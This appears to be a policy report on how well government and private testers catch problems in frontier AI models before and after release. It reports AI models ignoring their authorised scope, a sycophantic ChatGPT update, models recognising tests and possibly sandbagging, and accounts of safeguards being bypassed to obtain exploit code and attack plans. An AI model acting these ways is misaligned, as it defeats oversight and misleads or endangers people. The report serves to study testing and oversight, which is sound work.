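The conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error let the models start further inside the network than planned. No human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also notes that most real organisations rely on cloud services, which the range did not include. The test therefore does not show that these models could break into any well-run company. Even so, a model beat the institute's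 hardest test much sooner than the institute had expected.

### When the findings arrived

A finding can change a release only if the developer receives it in time. Someone also has to publish the finding before the public can judge how the developer responded.

| What the testers examined | When the developer learned of the findings | When the public learned | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent's security | After release in July 2025 | 12 September 2025 | Repair within one business day |
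| OpenAI's biological safeguards | In stages from May 2025 | 12 September 2025 | Repeated repairs |
| Anthropic's filters | Before and after deployment | 12 September 2025 | Repairs and one redesign |
| Mythos Preview's cyber capability | No public date | April 2026 | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra's respect for limits | Before release on 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026, more on 28 September | None reported |
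| Both Astra models on Zero Energy | No public date | 1 December 2026 | Official warning to defenders |

None of the public accounts of these cases mentions a postponed release. OpenAI had the British results on Astra's behaviour before launch and published them in the system card the same day it released the model. It added a system that monitors customers' agents for unauthorised actions, but it attributes this to its experience using Astra internally.

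The findings with clear effects concern safeguards and product security, where a developer can fix problems quickly without delaying the launch. A capability or a tendency to ignore limits is harder to remove, and findings of this kind have led to the least recorded change.

### Two decisions the developers made themselves

The companies themselves decided on the largest changes to a release in this period. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. UK AISI published its test results the same month, but neither its summary nor the press reports of the test link the restriction to those results. The model's main effect on government was on policy. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the White House was considering a compulsory review of new models,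 prompted by Mythos.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to a fear that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. UK AISI had measured the same kind of failure in GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had known about that finding for at least three weeks. That finding may have made the company take its own tests more seriously, but the reports credit only the internal tests for the decision.

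Supporters and critics of inspection can both cite these decisions. They show that a developer can find a serious problem first and cancel a launch because of it, so a government won't have to catch some dangerous models. But outsiders hear mostly about launches that companies cancel. If another company saw similar results and released its model anyway, the public might not know.

### What the government added

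The Astra simulation is the best argument for using an outside tester. UK AISI used incidents at several organisations to build a test that OpenAI had not run, and its result pointed in the opposite direction to OpenAI's. The ChatGPT Agent case shows the value of unusual skills, because the testers had to combine conventional hacking with attacks on AI. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC could also warn every organisation in the country. Its advice included fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and taking old systems offline if nobody can monitor them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If a company gave the same advice, readers might take it for marketing.

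Classified knowledge hardly appears in these cases. The published findings rest on skill in computer security, biology and AI, which private experts also have. The American agreements allow testing in classified environments, as NIST announced in May 2026, but any results would be secret. Governments' classified knowledge may be a sound reason to give them early access, but the public has no evidence to check this.

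Private testers have also found flaws that developers fixed before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a clearer sequence of dates than any of the government cases. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received the model on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection.

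Testers can also have too little time to settle much. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests by Apollo Research, a private group that had three days. Apollo saw little deception, but at the model's highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples contained signs that it had identified the situation as a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way. A government team with three days would have faced the same problem.

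### Why nobody can calculate a catch rate

A catch rate is the number of major problems that inspectors catch, divided by the number that exist in the models they should have inspected:

catch rate = caught ÷ (caught + not caught).

Neither number is public. Most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations are unpublished, and in June 2026 officials told it to stop issuing public assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The number of evaluations is not the number of models tested, because testers can evaluate the same model several times, and it doesn't show how many problems they caught.

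Opening the files would show how many major problems CAISI caught, but not what share of all major problems that was. If it had caught six, its catch rate would be 75% if eight had existed, but only 10% if sixty had. Problems that inspectors missed become known only when someone else finds them or when they cause harm. The total includes problems that surfaced after a release, as with Anthropic's Fable 5, and those that nobody has noticed yet.

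It is hard to tell how many serious problems government testers have caught that companies would have missed. UK AISI's dozen or so reports to OpenAI may describe separate dangers or different ways to reach the same one. Some of the flaws might never have led to serious harm. OpenAI might have found others itself, since it also ran more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards.

Testers can measure what share of problems they catch by planting defects, so that the total is known. In an auditing game, one team prepares some models with a known defect, and a second team tries to identify them without being told which they are. If the second team identifies 12 of 20 defective models, its catch rate in that game is 60%. The AI Security Institute has used such a game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. This approach is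 limited because planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones, or different in other ways.

Testers can also estimate how many flaws they have missed by having two teams search the same model independently and comparing their lists. If the first team finds 10 flaws, the second finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, the second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20. The two teams together know of 14, so about 6 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. CAISI and UK AISI, which both tested Anthropic's filters, could make such an estimate if each kept its own list. The estimate would probably be too low, because teams with similar training tend to find the same flaws, and it would not include dangers that neither team had thought to look for.

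## What came to light only after release?

Some problems become known only once customers have a model. The best-documented case is a bypass of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the British and American governments had tested before release. In three other cases, government auditors got attack plans out of four popular chatbots, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, and people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others.

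### The release and recall of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), one of Fable 5's most important protections is a set of filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous hacking. When they block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

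In its system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 in tests of skills such as writing exploits, while Fable 5, with its classifiers on, performed about as well as Opus 4.8. An attacker who got completely past the classifiers would have had the capabilities of Mythos 5.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent a total of thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Nobody found a universal bypass. Anthropic does not say how many of those hours the two governments contributed. At launch, Anthropic warned that narrower bypasses were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

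Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the directive, which required an export licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's own foreign employees needed one too. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) notes that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

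The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials worried that criminals or hostile states could do the same.

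Anthropic replied the same day that the bypass was narrow and little more than a request for ordinary code repair. It said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that if officials applied this standard to the whole industry, they would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

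On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, with the government's help, that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

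Alongside the technical repair, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to help them, provide computing power for their work, and tell officials quickly about significant bypasses. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. He announced publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the executive order he was working under had not set up an approval process.

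### Was it a miss or a false alarm?

If the bypass gave the public the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, the inspectors missed a major problem, but if it only gave them abilities that weaker models already had, the Commerce Department raised a false alarm.

Three days after launch, the government had a report of a bypass that weeks of official testing had apparently not found, and Anthropic then thought it worth building a new classifier. This could mean that the inspectors missed a problem, or that they had seen similar bypasses and judged them harmless. Anthropic says every bypass disclosed to it by 12 June had produced either harmless answers or minor findings.

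The best evidence for a false alarm is a comparison Anthropic made after the directive, when it tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit, so an attacker would have gained nothing from using Fable 5 on these flaws.

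Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the evidence it describes is the comparison, which covers only the flaws that Amazon happened to report. A bypass that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws in one program might get it to find difficult ones in another. A better test would start with, say, 50 flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 cannot, and then use the bypass to ask Fable 5 for them. The bypass would be serious if Fable 5 found 40 of them, and Anthropic would be right if it found none.

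Anthropic also had a financial reason to play down the bypass, since it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June. The government was not neutral either. The defence secretary had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, and the two were in court over it. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This supports the company's reading, but only the company has reported it.

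Anthropic's later conduct fits its claim that finding flaws is much less dangerous than exploiting them. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic kept Fable 5's safeguards but allowed some work on vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 is substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, so this doesn't prove that the same work was safe with Fable 5.

On the public evidence, a false alarm is more likely than a miss. Officials treated a minor weakness as a major one and lifted the controls after a fairly small repair. Secret evidence could change this judgement, for example if Amazon or an intelligence agency had shown that the technique worked on harder targets.

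A precaution can be reasonable even if the alarm turns out to be false. As a hypothetical example, if a suspension costs $500 million and a serious bypass in public hands would cause $20 billion in damage, the suspension is worth its cost when the chance that the bypass is serious exceeds 2.5%. On 12 June an official could easily have put the chance higher than that. Keeping the suspension in place for 19 days is harder to defend. Anthropic says it checked the report against other models, including GPT-5.5, on the day of the directive. The Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI could have repeated that check quickly.

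Officials also had no agreed scale for deciding how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could discover or obtain it

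Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison is right, but it might score high on the last two because the request was so ordinary. The published draft doesn't explain how to combine the scores. If users of the scale averaged them, a harmless trick that anyone can perform could score the same as a dangerous one that only experts can. It would make more sense to consider the first point before the others, since a bypass that adds nothing to existing tools can do little extra damage, however easy it is.

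### Attack plans from four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, tested chatbots without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the report, GAO-27-108814, which came out on 18 November 2026.

GAO investigators tested the four most widely used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), they randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario in which an explosive device causes mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform refused to answer or otherwise blocked the investigators at some point, but they got around these safeguards and obtained usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours. GAO has not published its prompts or revealed which platform produced which plan.

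To judge the results, GAO consulted experts, did its own research and visited some of the places named in the plans. It concluded that the plans were "largely viable", but they also contained mistakes. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that one plan chose a date with no event scheduled. GAO did not test every instruction, for safety reasons.

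The investigators succeeded in all four attempts, which shows that these safeguards did not reliably stop a determined user. But four attempts give only a rough idea of how often an attacker would succeed. Even if each attempt had only a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed about 5% of the time. The investigators were also trained professionals, so other users may succeed less often. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and should not be used to compare the platforms.

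A bigger gap is that GAO's tests had no control group. An attack plan from a chatbot is a major problem only if it helps the attacker more than a search engine or a library would, and GAO did not measure this. It accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered the question of speed out of scope. The tests therefore show that the safeguards failed, but not how much danger the failure added.

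It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot, because the investigators combined its answers with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated these contributions. GAO replied that ChatGPT had in the end provided information that could be used in an attack.

OpenAI's own review shows that a persistent user can succeed even when a chatbot rarely fails. According to IBTimes UK, the company reviewed 325 responses and ran the same requests through its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged three responses to fall short of its policies and that Astra refused the requests that led to them. If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1% of the responses broke the company's rules. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its results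 with Astra.

The other companies raised different objections. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said that the paid American accounts GAO used are lower risk than free or foreign ones, and that it moderates accounts differently. That difference explains the result but is not very reassuring, since an attacker can also pay for an account. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful material by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings.

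### Had a government tested these models before?

Governments had worked on the safeguards of at least two of the four model families GAO tested before those families were released. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions GAO tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. UK AISI had worked on the safeguards of the first GPT-5, and both UK AISI and CAISI had worked on those of Claude Opus 4. By September 2025, OpenAI had also worked with CAISI for more than a year to test its models' capabilities.

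Google and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI only in May 2026, after releasing Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4. UK AISI may still have seen one or both models, and CAISI may have done so informally.

UK AISI's published work with OpenAI concerned biological misuse, while GAO asked about bombs and the electrical grid, so GAO's results don't show that the earlier testers did poor work. A company can build strong filters for questions about pathogens and still leave its chatbot fairly easy to talk into helping with a conventional attack. Governments may have had good reason to start with biology, where the possible death toll is much higher, but many more people can build a bomb than can grow a pathogen.

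GAO's tests were themselves a government inspection, carried out after release. Because the tests were covert, the companies could not prepare for them, and the investigators used the same products as ordinary customers. But secrecy can slow repairs. GAO tested the platforms in spring, and the companies' replies date from October. In Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic is still asking for details so that it can reproduce the results. By contrast, OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them. GAO could keep its tests covert and still give each company the full record as soon as testing ends.

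### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A developer can also release a harmful change that looks too small to need an inspection. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

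The flattery came from several changes that had each looked useful alone. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for good answers, and for this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new reward favoured agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

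The update scored generally well in OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the release process had no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests focused on deliberate misuse. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the good scores over their impression and released the update.

OpenAI saw the problem within days. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a launch over behaviour problems, even ones that are hard to measure.

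It is uncertain whether the flattery was a major problem, because the amount of harm is unknown. OpenAI raised concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and risky behaviour. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the flattery had led one in a million of them to do something seriously harmful, 500 people would have been affected in this way. A laboratory test with a few thousand conversations would be very unlikely to include one of them, but it could easily have measured how often the model agreed with a bad idea.

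Government inspectors would probably never have seen this GPT-4o update, because OpenAI expected it to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and fully inspecting each one would have taken up much of the inspectors' time. It would be more realistic for the company to run a short, standard set of behaviour tests itself and report the results to the government.

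### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. They were misusing an obvious capability, which a tester could have discovered in a few minutes by uploading a photograph and asking for such an image.

National-security testing is a poor way to catch this kind of harm because it focuses on cyberattacks and weapons. The images usually fall outside this report's definition of a major problem, although they can seriously harm the people in them. A government that wants to prevent such images needs a rule about what an image tool may produce and a test of whether the tool follows it. The test would not require classified knowledge or access to the model's internals.

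### Which conditions failed

The table applies the six conditions for a catch to the four cases. For GPT-4o, it also counts OpenAI's own review, because the company's account doesn't mention any government inspection.

| Case | Who found the problem | Condition that failed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 bypass | Amazon researchers | Right judgement, by officials after release. If the bypass was serious: the problem did not show in the tests, or inspectors misjudged it | The government's evidence is not public |
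| Attack plans from chatbots | GAO investigators | Tests looking for the problem, at least for ChatGPT. Perhaps submission for Gemini and Grok | No comparison with web search |
| GPT-4o's flattery | OpenAI, after release | Tests looking for the problem, then right judgement of the expert testers' unease | Amount of harm unknown |
| Grok images | People who saw or used the tool | Tests looking for the problem. Perhaps submission | Serious harm, but outside the definition of a major problem |

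In most of these cases, testers apparently had not looked for the problem. Four cases cannot show how often each condition fails, partly because the public is more likely to hear about a chatbot anyone can try than about a model a company uses only internally. But they suggest that better access or more computing power would not have been enough, because a team with both could still test a model only on pathogens.

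Adding a test after each surprise, as OpenAI did for sycophancy, helps only when a similar problem comes up again. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o by using the model, without a test for the problem. Inspectors could set aside some time for this kind of open-ended use, and agree with the developer beforehand on what happens if experienced testers are uneasy about a model that has passed every test.

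## How many tests would it take to rule out a rare failure?

Inspectors who test for the right problem can still miss it if it rarely occurs. Running a model 10,000 times without a failure shows that failures are uncommon, but if people use the model a billion times a day, an uncommon failure can still happen often.

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, every test resembles an ordinary use, and no test affects another. The chance that n tests all come out clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually ask which p would produce one only 5% of the time:

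(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a model passes every test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests. After 10,000 clean tests, that limit is 3 in 10,000. At an assumed billion uses a day, a model failing at that rate would fail 300,000 times daily.

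| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day this allows at a billion uses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

These are upper limits. The true number of failures may be zero, but tests that find no failures can't show whether it is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour is much rarer than 1 in n, a sample of n almost always contains no examples, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Most failures will do little harm, but if one in 100,000 helped someone cause a disaster, 300,000 failures a day would mean three disasters a day.

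### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation engineers faced this problem when they began using software to control aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The requirement is therefore not absurdly strict, especially since an aircraft has many critical systems.

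Testing alone cannot show that software fails no more than once per billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

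Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justify even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failures, and reaching even odds for a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure. Any greater confidence must come from something other than the test.

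Engineers can also test a program, fix each fault they find, and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six stages of repair. On that trend, it would reach their target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which makes the earlier tests less informative. The same problems arise when a developer retrains a model's filters after each round of attacks.

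Engineers can also build several versions of a program and use the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent errors would produce. AI developers also combine safeguards to make failures rarer. If a model's own refusals and a separate filter each let through 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, the two together might let through only 1 in a million. But if a disguised request that gets past one usually gets past the other, the combined rate is closer to 1 in 1,000.

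A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next model. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of prior ignorance, a method that has succeeded n times out of n has an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. If a developer's first ten models were all safe, the expected chance that the next one will be safe is 11/12, or about 92%, provided it resembles the earlier ones.

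Cheap computing has relaxed some of these limits. If each test cost one cent, three billion tests of a chatbot would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but warned that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation and the marking are sound. No team of people can read three billion answers, so software has to mark them. If the software overlooks half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, people must check 300,000 false alarms.

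The two authors also rejected the idea of a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Another response is to rely less on the software. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini noted that British nuclear guidelines never let a plant's designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed more safety had to add separate protection. A firm that uses an AI agent can similarly require a person to approve large payments, however well the agent has done in tests.

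### Attackers and long tasks

The rule of three bounds the failure rate for ordinary users reasonably well if the tests resemble what they do. Attackers, however, look for inputs that make a model fail. An input that would turn up once in a billion random tests may work nearly every time it is used, and whoever finds it can share it, so three billion clean tests would offer little protection against attackers.

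Even an unskilled attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts, by the same calculation as the rule of three.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often harmful answers appear when a model is asked the same question many times. The study put 313 undisguised harmful questions to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the questions produced something harmful. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Software judged which answers were harmful, and if it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the questions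 would look dangerous even if every answer were harmless. The much lower result for Olmo, with the same software, suggests that such errors were rarer than that. The experiment also lacked the filters and account controls that might stop a customer long before 10,000 attempts.

It is harder to say what counts as one test of an agent. Ten runs of 1,000 steps each contain 10,000 steps, but an agent that misunderstands its instructions at step 5 may act on the mistake for the rest of the run. Because the steps are not independent, ten clean runs are closer to ten tests than to 10,000. With so few runs, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26% on the chance of failure per run. By the same calculation, a model that fails all ten attempts to break into a simulated network could still have a success rate of about one in four.

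Testers also can't save money by stopping each run early, because they would miss many failures. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which presents a framework for automated tests of agents, analyzes 170 unsafe runs by 12 models. In 93 of them, the model first did something unsafe within its first two turns. In the other 77 it did so later, so a two-turn test would have missed it.

### Finding a capability and failing to find one

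*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A single break-in to a test network is enough to prove that a model is capable of it, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the instructions, tools and amount of effort used in that test.

In a published security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The model itself had not changed, so the 5% result had greatly understated what it could do.

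Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. They allow an exception in principle for misuse, because inspectors only need to know what an attacker could get out of the model. If inspectors search harder and more skilfully than any attacker, with advantages such as a version without safeguards or permission to retrain the model, their failure to find a danger is good evidence that an attacker won't find one either. Inspectors can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a hostile state. They also lose their advantages if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them.

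That exception does not cover a model that might act against its operators' wishes, because it could use abilities no tester has managed to bring out. It might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly on it.

A clean test result is some evidence that a model is safe, though not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the test would have found the problem if it existed. Passing a test that catches four in five dangerous models is much more reassuring than passing one that catches one in five, but inspectors rarely know how often their test catches dangerous models.

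### False alarms among 200 models

Inspectors who find a capability can still be wrong about what it means. They may credit a model with real skill when it has only exploited the test, or treat an ability as dangerous when attackers can already get it elsewhere. Even a fairly accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct ones if major problems are rare.

Take 200 models, of which 10 have a major problem. The test detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190.

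| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Major problem | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No major problem | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

The test flags 27 models, 8 of which are dangerous, and passes 2 other dangerous models. A flagged model has only about a 30% chance of being dangerous, because there are so many harmless models that even a small error rate among them produces 19 false alarms. A model that passes has about a 1.2% chance of having a major problem, compared with 5% before the test. Both results are therefore informative, but if a government banned every flagged model, most of the banned models would be harmless.

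If only 2 of the 200 models were dangerous, the test would flag about 21 models, and only one or two of those would be dangerous. A more lenient test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous models.

Inspectors could give the 27 flagged models a second test with the same error rates. If its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would confirm about 6 of the 8 dangerous models and clear about 17 of the 19 harmless ones. However, about 4 dangerous models would now get through instead of 2. As with the voting programs, two tests that tended to make the same mistakes would do worse.

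### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from a sample with no failures if they measure how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast risks at a larger scale than they test.

For each test question, they estimate p, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it has not yet done so. They often calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of one particular harmful answer, so the method works best with grey-box access. Then they convert p to a score,

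s = −ln(−ln p),

and keep the ten questions with the highest scores. Among these, the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least s falls roughly along a straight line as s rises. Extending the line from 1,000 questions gives a forecast of how dangerous the worst question among 100,000 is likely to be.

The team tried this on questions about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But for the most dangerous question, the average error across all the sample sizes they tried was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because a developer might rely on one when deciding to release a model.

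Jones and colleagues tested their method at scales up to 1,000 times the size of the sample. Going from 1,000 questions to a billion uses would mean extrapolating a thousand times further than that. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The method therefore helps account for the volume of use, but not for an attacker who invents a new approach.

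Researchers have since tried to estimate the rate of rare failures in steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) first estimate how often a model crosses a low threshold of bad behaviour. They then vary the inputs that crossed it and estimate how many of the variations cross a higher threshold. If one in ten inputs crosses the threshold at each of four steps, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, although no step had to measure a rate below 1 in 10. The method needs only a model's answers, and as few as 200 were enough for an estimate. The team applied it to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

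So far the method has measured only answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves, which are easy to score. Nobody has an equally simple scale for how close an answer comes to helping with a weapon. The inputs also came from a mathematical procedure, not from users, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in actual use. They add that OpenAI has a method that imitates real conversations, but that it loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

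### Looking inside the model

Testers with access to a model's internal activity can estimate how often a rare failure happens by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues alter the activity to make the model more likely to answer harmful questions. They sample answers from this unsafe version and calculate how much less likely the original model was to give each one. For example, if the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's failure rate is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

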